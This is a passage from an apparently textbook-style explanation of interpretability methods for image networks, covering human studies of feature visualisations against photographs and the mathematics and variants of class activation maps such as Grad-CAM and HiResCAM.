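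Ten participants were right in 82% of trials with generated images, so the images contain useful information about the channel. With photographs, they were right in 92% of trials, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average and more confident. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs worked better.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, they varied the number of reference images. Photographs did better each time.

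| Experiment | Reference images | Score with generated images | Score with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 strong and 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | 9 strong and 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 1 strong | about 65% | 73% |

The score for generated images differs by ten points between the first two rows, although the presentation was the same, so its exact value is uncertain.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to photographs. Supporters of generated images had also claimed that these show more precisely what a unit responds to, because they don't have to look like anything in a dataset. If so, the extra precision should have helped in this test.

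People who knew convolutional networks did about as well as those who didn't, with no significant difference between the groups. People scored only slightly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as particularly easy to interpret than on random ones, and this difference was not significant either.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so a row of dog photographs cannot show whether a unit's response depends on the whole face or only the eyes, a weakness that the first task does not reveal. A generated image might show the eyes alone. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this advantage with a task about causes.

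Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The experiment involved 323 people online, and the analysis covers five groups of 50. Four groups saw reference images: generated images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. The fifth group saw no reference images.

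The group without references scored 60%, the group with generated images 67%, and the other three between 66% and 67%. Seeing any references helped a little, but it didn't matter which ones. A simple rule that ignores the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%. The two researchers who designed the task also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so careless answers do not explain the low scores.

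A large square may cover both the eye and much of the face, so the task could be too coarse to show the benefit of a precise image. The averages also don't show how much scores differed between units. Participants did well on a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to 50% or just above it on most.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-choice task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

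With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for all the networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With generated images, scores tended to be lower for networks that classified more accurately. Some of this decline may come from the visualisation method, which researchers had tuned mainly for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network, but they left vision transformers out of the generated-image tests because there was no generally accepted way to visualise them.

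Photographs helped participants more than generated images in every network tested with both. One of these was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a type of network that needs little prior to produce natural-looking images. Its generated images helped participants more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, so a more natural appearance helps, but photographs were still far better.

The most worrying result came when people had to choose between photographs with slightly less extreme activations. Earlier tests had used those with the very highest and lowest activations. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues instead chose photographs from the 99th percentile of activations and kept the same reference images. Scores dropped almost to 50% with generated reference images and also fell sharply with reference photographs. So even when people can interpret a unit's strongest responses, they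 may be unable to predict how it responds to more ordinary pictures.

### A shortcut in the choice task

Participants can also pick the right photograph without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references show corn and one of the two photographs does too, they can choose the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

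This makes it hard to compare networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%. Measured against the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

The shortcut could also explain part of photographs' advantage over generated images, since weakly activating photographs are probably easier to recognise and rule out. However, Borowski and colleagues ran trials with only strongly activating references, and photographs did better in those trials too.

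Colin and colleagues developed a task without this shortcut, in which participants click where they expect a feature to respond in a new photograph. They tested sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers with 377 participants, some of whom described the features in words instead of clicking. The networks' click scores ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where chance is 50. As a reference for each feature, participants saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heat maps of the feature's response, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the MACO image contributed.

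People's confidence was a poor guide. Participants who described features were most confident about those of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but these features had the lowest score in the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions.

### Whether newer priors change the verdict

All the direct comparisons with photographs used the Fourier method, so they may be unfair to newer methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO with 174 participants on the covered-squares task. The choice of visualisation significantly affected the scores, and people did better with MACO than with the Fourier method. But the units came from the output layer, where each unit corresponds to a class. Knowing that a unit responds to dogs is often enough to guess which square matters, so the result may not carry over to units inside the network.

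Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people, who rated how well generated images matched a given word and how well they matched photographs that strongly activate the unit. The participants also described images in their own words and did a multiple-choice task. VITAL had the best results, but it had an advantage in the photograph rating because it builds its images from the activations that such photographs produce.

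These studies suggest that better priors make generated images easier to understand and more useful for predictions. They do not show that such images are more useful than the photographs. The quality scores reported for EnergyDPS, the diffusion method, cannot show whether they are either.

### Whether both kinds of image take the same path

A generated image could also mislead because the network processes it differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this with images generated for GoogLeNet's class outputs. The correct interpretation of these units is known, since the output for a class should respond to photographs of that class. A good generated image for "cat" should therefore activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

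For each layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations of a generated image and those of photographs of the same class. They put this on a scale with two reference points:

similarity = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, and the generated image has a correlation of 0.25 with photographs of its class, the similarity is (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the generated image resembles its class as much as another photograph of that class would, and 0 means it resembles its class no more than a photograph from a different class would.

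The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Early layers should show some difference, because a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph. But the similarity stayed low even in layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects, where a cat image should have something in common with photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

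This conclusion is a little too strong, since people who saw images from the same method predicted responses to photographs better than chance. The low similarity shows that an image can strongly excite the right output even when the network processes it in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues suggest repeating the check for every new method, but a high similarity would not prove that a method is reliable. VITAL in particular should score highly almost automatically, because it directly matches activations from several layers.

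### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one would have to know about a network to be sure that a visualisation is reliable. Suppose a perfect search finds the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. With no other knowledge, the safest prediction of the unit's activation on a new image is the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general, no prediction rule based on the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a unit with the same two extreme images on which the rule does no better than the midpoint.

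The images that activate a unit most and least may not tell you how it responds to other images. Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is a·x₁ + b·x₂, where the weights a and b are positive and add up to 1. Whatever the weights are, the highest activation is 1, when both pixels are 1, and the lowest is 0, when both are 0. But for the image (1, 0), the activation is a, which could be 0.9, close to the maximum, or 0.1, close to the minimum. You can't tell which from the two extreme images.

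The guarantees under different assumptions are as follows.

| What one knows about the unit | What the two extreme images guarantee |
|---|---|
| Its activation is constant, or a straight-line function of a single number | Exact prediction for any image |
| Its activation changes with the image by no more than a known, small rate | Whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | Nothing beyond the midpoint |
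| It belongs to an ordinary trained neural network | Nothing beyond the midpoint |

The first two rows require far more knowledge than anyone usually has about a unit in a large network. However, the proof concerns the worst case, and most real units are probably easier to interpret. A few photographs would give no guarantee either, since they also show the activation for only a few inputs. An interpretation therefore needs separate evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also warn outside auditors against relying on visualisations, because someone who controls a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

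### Images that match a code but look like noise

The experiments so far concern activation maximisation. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the equivalent of inversion in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their loss was much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but they placed no other constraint on the image. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

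They made such images from several layers of ten image networks. They accepted an image only if the network assigned it to the photograph's class and its code matched the photograph's far better than the codes of two random training images match each other. Participants then chose each image's category from 16 options, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Twenty-two participants judged images from five of the networks, and 21 judged images from the other five, which had been trained on larger datasets.

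People could recognise many images from the early layers, but their scores fell with depth and were close to chance for the last layers. Many of the images from those layers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, but the networks recognised the images as easily as the original photographs. Feather and colleagues tried other ways of running the search, but people still could not recognise the results. Most of the codes matched almost perfectly, so a failed search does not explain why.

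The foxes that Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered from deep layers are recognisable largely because of the penalties, which act as a prior. The same deep-layer code fits both a natural-looking fox and an image that people see as noise, and the prior favours the fox. Inversion with a prior is therefore suitable for finding which differences between natural images a layer discards, such as the position of a bird's legs, but it gives a misleading picture of the full range of images that the layer encodes as a fox.

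According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), of the changes that Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training did the most to make networks more similar to people in this respect. Even so, people recognised the images from the late layers of every network much less well than photographs.

Much of the problem seems specific to each network, because images that people failed to recognise were usually hard for other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching the codes of several convolutional networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. But the extra networks then act as a prior and remove the peculiarities of the network under study, which may be what someone wants to find.

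### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Units with several meanings, such as the channel for dog faces and flowers, are often explained by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If the network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent features, each unit contributes to several features.

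A single maximal image can easily hide that a unit responds to more than one thing. Suppose dog faces raise a unit's activation to 10 and flowers raise it to 8. The generated image with the highest activation shows a dog, and if the dataset contains enough dogs, so do the nine highest-ranking photographs. Neither shows that the unit also responds to flowers. The generated image may also combine both, like the mixture of eyes, feathers and fur that Szokalski and Modrzejewski found in Stable Diffusion. It is then hard to tell whether the unit responds to several features or to one complex feature.

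Running more searches from random starts helps, because some may end at a flower. If one search in five does, four searches will all miss the flowers 41% of the time, ten searches 11% and twenty searches 1%. But if nearly every search leads to dogs, running more searches won't solve the problem.

Looking at moderate activations also helps. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues' formula, a higher β makes strongly activating images more common among the samples. If dogs and flowers are equally common in natural images, flowers make up 27% of the samples showing either one at β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 2. A user who generates images only at high activations will probably never see the flowers.

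The same applies to photographs. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites Fong and Vedaldi's advice to show examples from several activation levels, so that extreme ones do not dominate. Drawing some photographs from each of several ranges, such as around the 85th, 95th and 99th percentiles, is better than lowering the cutoff, because strong activations are rare and most of the photographs selected with a lower cutoff may lie just above it.

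Photographs bring back the problem of things that usually occur together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use probes to show how serious this problem is. Probes are small linear classifiers trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. For 148 concepts in ResNet-50, ordinary probes were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained new probes, using the first probes' false positives as positive examples. For "horse", these were photographs without a horse that the first probe had classified as containing one. Although the new probes were trained without any examples of the concept they were meant to detect, they still reached 74%.

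A proposed meaning can therefore seem to predict a unit's responses well and still be wrong. Testing whether a unit responds to horses requires photographs of horses in unusual places and of empty fields, as well as of horses in fields.

### A test in a brain scanner

Most of the tests above compare a visualisation with the network that produced it. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports a measurement made outside the network. Shinkle and Lescroart generated images to excite parts of the human brain and showed them to people in an fMRI scanner, which records changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

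They first built a model that predicts brain responses from images. They ran film clips through Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and reduced the output of its layers to about 78,000 numbers per frame. They then fitted a linear model to brain recordings of people watching the clips, to predict each voxel's response from these numbers. This linear model acts as an extra last layer of the network, so activation maximisation can search for the image with the highest predicted response. They ran the search for 2,500 steps, using the Fourier method and random transformations.

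The images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for early visual areas had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the picture. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant for three regions in one person but only for a face area in the other.

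They also generated images from the predicted responses of four people and showed the images to four other people. A face area, a body area and an early visual area each responded significantly more to the images made for that area.

Images that only exploited quirks of Inception V3 would be unlikely to excite the intended brain region, so the result shows that activation maximisation can find visual features that the brain also responds to. But the experiment compared generated images with each other, so it does not show whether they excite a face area more than ordinary photographs of faces do. It also tested large brain regions whose preferences were mostly known, which is easier than interpreting an unknown unit in a network.

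### A checklist for judging a visualisation

1. **Find out how the researchers chose the unit.** Striking examples may not be typical.
2. **Compare the activation with that of photographs.** If the generated image excites the unit less than the best photographs do, the search or the prior has held it back. If the activation is several times higher, the image may show behaviour that never occurs in normal use.
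3. **Repeat the search from at least ten random starts.** If the images fall into separate groups, the unit may have several meanings.
4. **Look at moderate activations too.** Generate images at several levels, or take photographs from several ranges of activation. A meaning that fits only the strongest examples is incomplete.
5. **Place real photographs next to the generated images.** If they suggest different meanings, neither is safe to accept without a further test.
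6. **Check what the prior contributes.** Use a different prior, or compare guided and unguided images from the same generator.
7. **Write down a prediction and test it on new photographs.** Include cases that separate the supposed feature from its usual surroundings. Compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as "the unit responds to the main object", as well as with chance.
8. **Change a photograph and measure the activation again.** Cover the supposed feature in one copy and an equally large area elsewhere in another. The first change should reduce the activation much more.
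9. **Compare the middle layers.** If a generated image for a class has no more in common there with photographs of that class than with other photographs, it is a poor guide to how the network recognises the class.
10. **Don't count confidence as evidence.** An image can seem obvious to everyone who sees it and still lead to wrong predictions.

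## Making a class activation map

A class activation map (CAM) divides the score for one class among the places in one photograph. Zhou and colleagues run the network once and calculate a weighted sum of its last feature maps, without the search or natural-image prior used to generate an image. They can do this because their networks end in global average pooling. An earlier architecture, Network in Network, used the same layer to prevent overfitting, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that it also makes a score easy to trace back to places in the image.

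### Splitting the score by position

Pooling adds up the values of each feature map f_k in the last convolutional layer:

F_k = Σ_{x,y} f_k(x,y)

The final layer multiplies each total by a weight w_k^c, which the network has learned for channel k and class c, and adds the products. The result is the logit:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · F_k = Σ_k w_k^c · Σ_{x,y} f_k(x,y)

These steps only add numbers and multiply them by constants, so the order of the two sums doesn't matter. One can add over the channels first, separately at each position, and over the positions afterwards:

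S_c = Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x,y)

The inner sum is the class activation map:

M_c(x,y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x,y)

The entries of a class activation map add up exactly to the class score (the logit). If the map has a 3 at some position, the activations there added 3 to the score. A gradient map, by contrast, relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. The sum is exact only if the network does nothing but multiply and add after pooling, so it is not exact for some newer networks, which have a normalisation step between pooling and the last layer.

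The weights also prevent a very active channel, such as the face channel in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a dog, from dominating the map for a class that hardly depends on it.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to dog faces and has the value 4 at the top left. Channel 2 responds to wheels and has the values 1 and 3 in the bottom row. Class A, "pomeranian", has a weight of 1 for channel 1 and −0.5 for channel 2. Class B, "mountain bike", has weights of 0.2 and 1.

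| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| M_A = f₁ − 0.5·f₂ | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| M_B = 0.2·f₁ + f₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.8 |

Calculating the scores in the usual order gives the same results: 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 for class A and 0.2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 4.8 for class B. The network gives "mountain bike" the higher score, but we can still make a map for "pomeranian", which is highest at the dog's face. The wheels have negative values in this map because they lowered the score for "pomeranian". If we kept only the positive values, they would add up to 4, twice the actual score.

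Zhou and colleagues call the pooling an average, but their formula is a sum. With N positions, averaging divides every F_k by N, so the entries of M_c must also be divided by N to add up to the score. This only rescales the map, and the picture stays the same because programs usually stretch each map to the full colour range. The difference matters when weights are copied between a network that sums and one that averages. In the example, averaging with the same weights would reduce the scores to 0.5 and 1.2, and the probability of "mountain bike" would fall from 94% to 67%. A network trained with averaging can make up for this by learning larger weights.

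The formula also omits the bias, the constant that a final layer normally adds to each class score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) keeps the bias and adds it at every position, so the class score is the average of these local scores. The added constant doesn't change the pattern of the map, but it can turn slightly negative values positive, which matters if the next step discards negative values.

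Karjauv also calculates the local scores for all classes at once and labels each cell of the grid with its highest-scoring class. A CAM requires the user to choose a class first, while this grid can reveal an object that the user hadn't thought of.

### Changing the three networks

Of the three networks in Zhou and colleagues' study, only GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling. Its last feature maps had just 7 by 7 positions, and Zhou and colleagues found that a finer grid located objects better. They therefore cut off the end of each network:

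| Network | Last layer kept | Layers removed | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv5 | Last pooling layer and all fully connected layers | 13 × 13 |
| VGG | conv5-3 | Last pooling layer and all fully connected layers | 14 × 14 |
| GoogLeNet | inception4e | Fourth pooling layer and everything after it | 14 × 14 |

They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear layer with softmax. The new convolution has 3 by 3 filters, a stride of 1 and a border of zeros one position wide, which keeps the grid the same size. In AlexNet, this convolution widens the receptive field from 163 to 195 pixels, because each filter covers two more steps of 16 pixels. One value in the map can therefore depend on most of the picture's width.

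The new linear layer has about a million weights, one for each combination of 1,024 channels and 1,000 classes. AlexNet's second fully connected layer alone had nearly 17 million. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the modified networks, continuing from their existing weights, on ILSVRC's 1.3 million training photographs. Training from scratch gave similar results. The training labels gave only the class of each photograph, with no boxes or outlines around objects.

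The changes made classification worse, as the errors on the validation photographs show.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, modified | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

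Zhou and colleagues put the usual loss of accuracy at 1 to 2%. That fits the rise in top-5 error for VGG and GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet's top-1 error rose by 3.1 percentage points. AlexNet lost much more because its accuracy depended heavily on its fully connected layers. Adding two convolutional layers before pooling recovered most of this loss.

A map from a modified network also explains only the modified network. If the original AlexNet misclassifies a dog as a ball, the modified version may not make the same mistake, or may make it for a different reason. This is less of a problem today because many networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, already end in global average pooling and one linear layer. One can make a CAM for them without changing or retraining them, as long as the coarser grid is good enough.

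### From the grid to a heat map

The remaining steps are the same for all these networks:

1. Run the photograph through the network and save the last feature maps before pooling.
2. Choose a class and look up its weights in the final layer.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Enlarge the sum to the size of the photograph.
5. Convert the values to colours and lay them over the photograph.

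For 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 positions, the third step takes about 200,000 multiplications, far fewer than running the network takes. Programs usually enlarge the map with bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new value from the four nearest grid values. This makes the heat map look smooth but adds no information, so sharp-looking boundaries between colours may lie several pixels from the actual edge of an object.

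Repeating steps 2 to 5 with other weights gives maps for other classes from the same run. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. In other examples from Zhou and colleagues, the maps highlight a hen's head, a barbell's plates and the bell in a bell cote. The maps tend to mark whatever distinguishes the class, which may be only part of the object.

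### Why average pooling and not maximum pooling

Global max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature map. Oquab and colleagues had used it earlier to find a point on an object with a network trained on image-level labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging encourages the network to find the whole object.

Suppose a feature map has the values 9, 3, 0 and 0, with the 9 at a dog's face and the 3 at its tail. The average is 3 and the maximum is 9. If training increases the response to the tail from 3 to 7, the average rises to 4, but the maximum is still 9. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position of the highest value, so training on this photograph does not strengthen the response to the tail, whereas average pooling gives every position an equal share of the gradient.

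Zhou and colleagues tested this argument by training the modified GoogLeNet once with average pooling and once with max pooling. The top-5 classification errors were similar (13.2% and 13.9%, respectively), but the network with average pooling located objects more accurately. This supports their argument, although the comparison covers only one architecture.

A network can learn to recognise objects locally from labels for whole images, even when most of the objects in those images have no label. Karjauv tested this with artificial images that each contained three to five different shapes from a set of 20. The label named only one of the visible shapes, chosen at random. Two networks trained from scratch named the labelled shape in about 26% of images, the score expected of a network that recognises every shape but has to guess which one is labelled. At positions covered by shapes, however,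 the local scores gave the class of a visible shape up to 94% of the time.

Averaging puts small objects at a disadvantage. On a grid of 14 by 14 positions, an object with a local score of 20 at a single position adds 20/196, or about 0.1, to the image's average score. A background with a local score of 2 over half the grid adds 1. Karjauv examined this effect on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. For five networks, the highest-scoring class for the whole image was correct in 4 to 23% of cases, but the correct class had the highest local score somewhere on the grid in 31 to 57%.

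Karjauv concludes that many errors arise when the network averages the local scores. The comparison favours the grid, because each cell can predict a different class and one correct cell counts as a hit. Some of these hits may be correct by chance, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors a different kind of pooling would correct.

### Maps for tasks the network never learned

Any linear classifier that takes the pooled values F_k as input has one weight per channel, and these weights can replace the network's own trained weights w_k^c in the formula. Zhou and colleagues ran photographs from other datasets through the modified GoogLeNet without changing the network, and saved the 1,024 pooled values for each photograph. They then trained a linear support vector machine on these values, a standard method for finding weights that separate examples of a class from everything else.

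They tested these classifiers on eight collections of scenes, objects and actions. On SUN397, which has 397 types of scene, accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 51.7% for classifiers using the original GoogLeNet's pooled values and 42.6% for those using AlexNet's second fully connected layer. On a dataset of 40 human actions, the figures were 70.6%, 72.0% and 54.9%. The changes for CAM reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks.

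In the action photographs, the maps often marked the object a person was using, such as the mop for "cleaning the floor", the pan and bowl for "cooking", and the toothbrush for "brushing teeth". The classifier had learned only to distinguish photographs of different actions, with no indication that these objects mattered.

For scenes, Zhou and colleagues used 4,675 photographs from ten categories, such as bathrooms and dining rooms. People had already outlined and named all the objects in them. The researchers made a map for each photograph and counted which objects overlapped most often with its strongest regions. They could compare these objects with the most common ones in each category. A rarer object may contribute more to identifying the scene than one that is common everywhere.

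Zhou and colleagues also trained a text detector with 350 street photographs that contained text and a random selection of outdoor scenes. The resulting maps highlighted signs and lettering, although none of the training photographs had boxes around the text. But the researchers presented the results in a few pictures and did not test the detector on separate photographs, so the experiment shows that the approach can find text but not how reliably.

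Karjauv ran a larger test with newer networks, which had been trained either without class labels or on images with captions. He kept their weights fixed and trained linear classifiers on their pooled output for the 80 object types in the MS-COCO dataset. Each training photograph had one label, even if it contained several types of object. When he applied the classifiers to individual positions, the best network, DINOv2, gave the correct class for at least one position on the object in 93.5% of cases. This criterion is easy to meet, but the result shows that the method still works with networks that were not trained to recognise the classes.

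### Grad-CAM: calculating the weights from gradients

A CAM needs one weight per channel and class. The original AlexNet and VGG have no such weights because several fully connected layers lie between their feature maps and the class scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate a replacement from the gradient. They differentiate the logit with respect to every value in a feature map and average the results:

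α_k^c = (1/N) · Σ_{x,y} ∂S_c/∂f_k(x,y)

The map is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

G_c(x,y) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · f_k(x,y) )

For a network with global average pooling, this gives almost the same map as CAM. The class score is then S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/N) · Σ_{x,y} f_k(x,y). Increasing any one value of f_k by a small amount increases the score by w_k^c/N times that amount, wherever the value is. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/N at every position, and so is its average α_k^c. Substituting this into the formula gives

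G_c(x,y) = ReLU( M_c(x,y) ) / N

With average pooling in the example above, Grad-CAM divides the "pomeranian" CAM values of 4, 0, −0.5 and −1.5 by 4 and sets the negative results to zero, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. The values for "mountain bike" are 0.2, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing by N does not change the heat map, but removing the negative values means that the entries no longer add up to the score.

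Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to remove the map's negative values because they want to show only what supports the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps located objects much less accurately. However, the negative values are important for explaining why a score is low, and in that case it is better to leave out the ReLU or show them in a separate map.

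Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works on an existing network without retraining. It needs one forward pass and a backward pass from the score to the feature maps. The score can be any output with a gradient, such as the score for a word in an image caption or for an answer to a question about a photograph. When one system correctly answered that a person was hitting a tennis ball, the map suggested that the system had relied on the surroundings rather than the ball.

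Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to simpler patterns, and their maps locate objects less well.

A network can also be designed so that making its heat maps requires neither gradients nor class weights. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) reserve the same number of last-layer feature maps for each class. A class's score is the average of all values in its maps, so averaging those maps over channels gives the same heat map as Grad-CAM. One run of the network produces the heat maps for all classes. Each score depends only on that class's own maps, which have no negative values, so evidence for one class can never count directly against another. In a test that removed the most highlighted pixels first, these heat maps did fairly well, but not as well as slower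 methods that cover parts of the image and run the network again.

### HiResCAM: keeping the gradient at each position

With global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. In other networks, the gradient can differ between positions. Draelos and Carin show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) that Grad-CAM may then highlight places that did not raise the score.

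A network might have one feature map of 2 by 2 positions and, in place of pooling, a fully connected layer that gives each position its own weight.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weight, equal to the gradient | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Actual contribution to the score | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

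The average gradient is 4/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the feature map. The map's highest value is at the top right, which lowered the score by 4. The location that raised the score by 5 looks much less important.

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and adds the products over the channels:

H_c(x,y) = Σ_k ( ∂S_c/∂f_k(x,y) ) · f_k(x,y)

In the example, this gives 5, −4, 0 and 0, which are the actual contributions. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradient always equals the weights, and the entries of H_c sum to the class score minus the bias. With global average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM, divided by N.

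The original AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so neither guarantee applies. Their gradients depend on which ReLUs the photograph activates, and measure only the effect of small changes. Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM has no guarantee for such networks.

| What follows the last feature maps | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | Exact | Same as CAM, apart from scale and negative values | Same as CAM, apart from scale |
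| One fully connected layer | Not defined | Can highlight the wrong places | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | Not defined | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in which one fully connected layer replaced pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the actual contributions for all 20 object types. HiResCAM's maps matched the contributions, but this follows from the proof, so it is not an independent finding.

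In their study of how people see the maps, online workers compared both maps side by side, without knowing which was which, for 250 combinations of photograph and class. For 16 of the 20 object types, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM region to be larger. For dogs, 71% of votes were for Grad-CAM's region as the larger and 14% were for the other map's. Workers also usually found Grad-CAM's regions smoother and more focused on the named object.

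People may prefer Grad-CAM's map to HiResCAM's even though it is less accurate. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall even though the network had used the lungs to detect a lung abnormality. A doctor who saw only that map might wrongly conclude that the network was unreliable.

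### Other ways of choosing the weights

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that develop or analyse class activation maps. Most of the methods add up weighted feature maps and differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero at a time and measures how much the class score falls. In a network with global average pooling and no bias, the fall is w_k^c · F_k, which can be calculated without running the network again, so the method is more useful for networks in which a channel's effect is harder to calculate. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the photograph and takes the resulting class score as the weight. It needs no gradients, but a layer with 1,024 channels requires 1,024 extra runs.

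Finer-CAM changes the score instead of the weights. It explains the difference between the scores for two similar classes, which removes the evidence common to both. In the first example, subtracting the map for "pomeranian" from the map for "mountain bike" gives −3.2, 0, 1.5 and 4.5. These values add up to 2.8, the difference between the two scores. The dog's face had a positive value in the map for "mountain bike", but its value here is −3.2 because it adds far more to the score for "pomeranian".

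### Vision transformers

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 196 patch vectors for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They are in reading order, so one can arrange them in a 14 by 14 grid and treat each of their 768 components as a feature map.

If the network averages the patch vectors and applies a linear layer to the result, the CAM formula works as before. But the standard ViT calculates its class scores from a separate class vector, which collects information from the patches through attention. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, a 2026 paper on training with rare classes, describes a workaround that discards the class vector, applies the class weights to each patch vector from the end of the last block, and enlarges the resulting grid.

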